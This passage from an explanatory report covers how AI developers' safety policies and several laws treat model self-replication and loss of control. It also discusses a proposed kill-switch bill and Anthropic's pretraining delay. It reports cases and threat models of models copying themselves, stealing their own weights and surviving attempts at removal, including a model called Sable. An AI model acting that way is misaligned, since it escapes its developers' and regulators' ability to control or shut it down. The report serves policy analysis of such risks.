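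| Policy | How it treats self-replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | A model with this ability needs the third level of protection |
| Anthropic's version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require the third level |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 (2026) | No longer among the thresholds for the third level |
| OpenAI's version 2 (2025) | Moved from a "tracked" category to a "research" one, so it no longer holds up a release |

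OpenAI's policy uses research categories for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all its tests for tracking, such as whether the threat is plausible and measurable. Anthropic's change is also defensible, because a small model that copies itself onto a rented chip may do no harm, and anyone can already make an open-weight model do it. Anthropic's leading models already had the third level of protection for other reasons, so dropping the threshold did not remove it.

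Still, the timing was awkward, because a threshold matters most when models are about to reach it. Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same year that it released Opus 4.6, which installed working copies on Palisade's easy targets far more reliably than its predecessors had. Anthropic and OpenAI could have replaced the old threshold with a higher one, such as a model's ability to copy itself, pay for its own hardware and survive attempts to remove it. METR described this kind of threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication. A company with such a threshold would still test its own models and decide whether they had crossed it.

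According to the text on congress.wiki, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would shift some testing from AI companies to a new federal program and require a report to Congress covering self-replication and scheming.

### What existing laws require

Existing laws mostly require companies to plan for a loss of control and report it afterward. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading their control, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

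The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control. It also gives them five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. China's 2024 national AI safety framework warns that AI might one day replicate itself and seek power, but the framework is not legally binding.

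None of these deadlines could stop a theft that takes less than two hours. Reports could still help regulators and other companies recognize the next attempt. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it injures or kills someone, and the attack on Hugging Face did neither.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says no rule requires developers to keep a working means of stopping their models. It says the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lieu and a Republican colleague proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require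 companies to build the technical means to do it.

A shutdown switch could stop the instances of Sable that steal the weights, but not a copy already running elsewhere. Inspectors could test the switch with unannounced drills, as they do with fire alarms.

### Slowing down one model at a time

Amodei opposes a halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he also wants companies to move more slowly. On November 30, 2026, he announced that his own company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had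 prompted the decision.

The delay is meant to make the theft of the next model's weights harder. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models the course of AI development, estimate that a 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates it.

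Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two claims are compatible, because losing six weeks can erase a large part of one company's lead without much effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects waiting periods to achieve more than a single delay if companies apply them to successive models.

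| Waiting period | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All of them are very uncertain.

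A waiting period would also delay one step in Sable's story, the training on its own answers the morning after the test. A 60-day wait would have given engineers time to study those answers first, though they might have found nothing. The wait would not have stopped Galvanic from selling the model to customers.

Lifland supports waiting periods but considers them far too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely without stopping, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

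For now, outsiders have little way to tell how much Anthropic's delay slowed its work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. The METR staff who now have employee-like access at Anthropic may be able to find out sooner, if the company's records cover how its chips were used in December.
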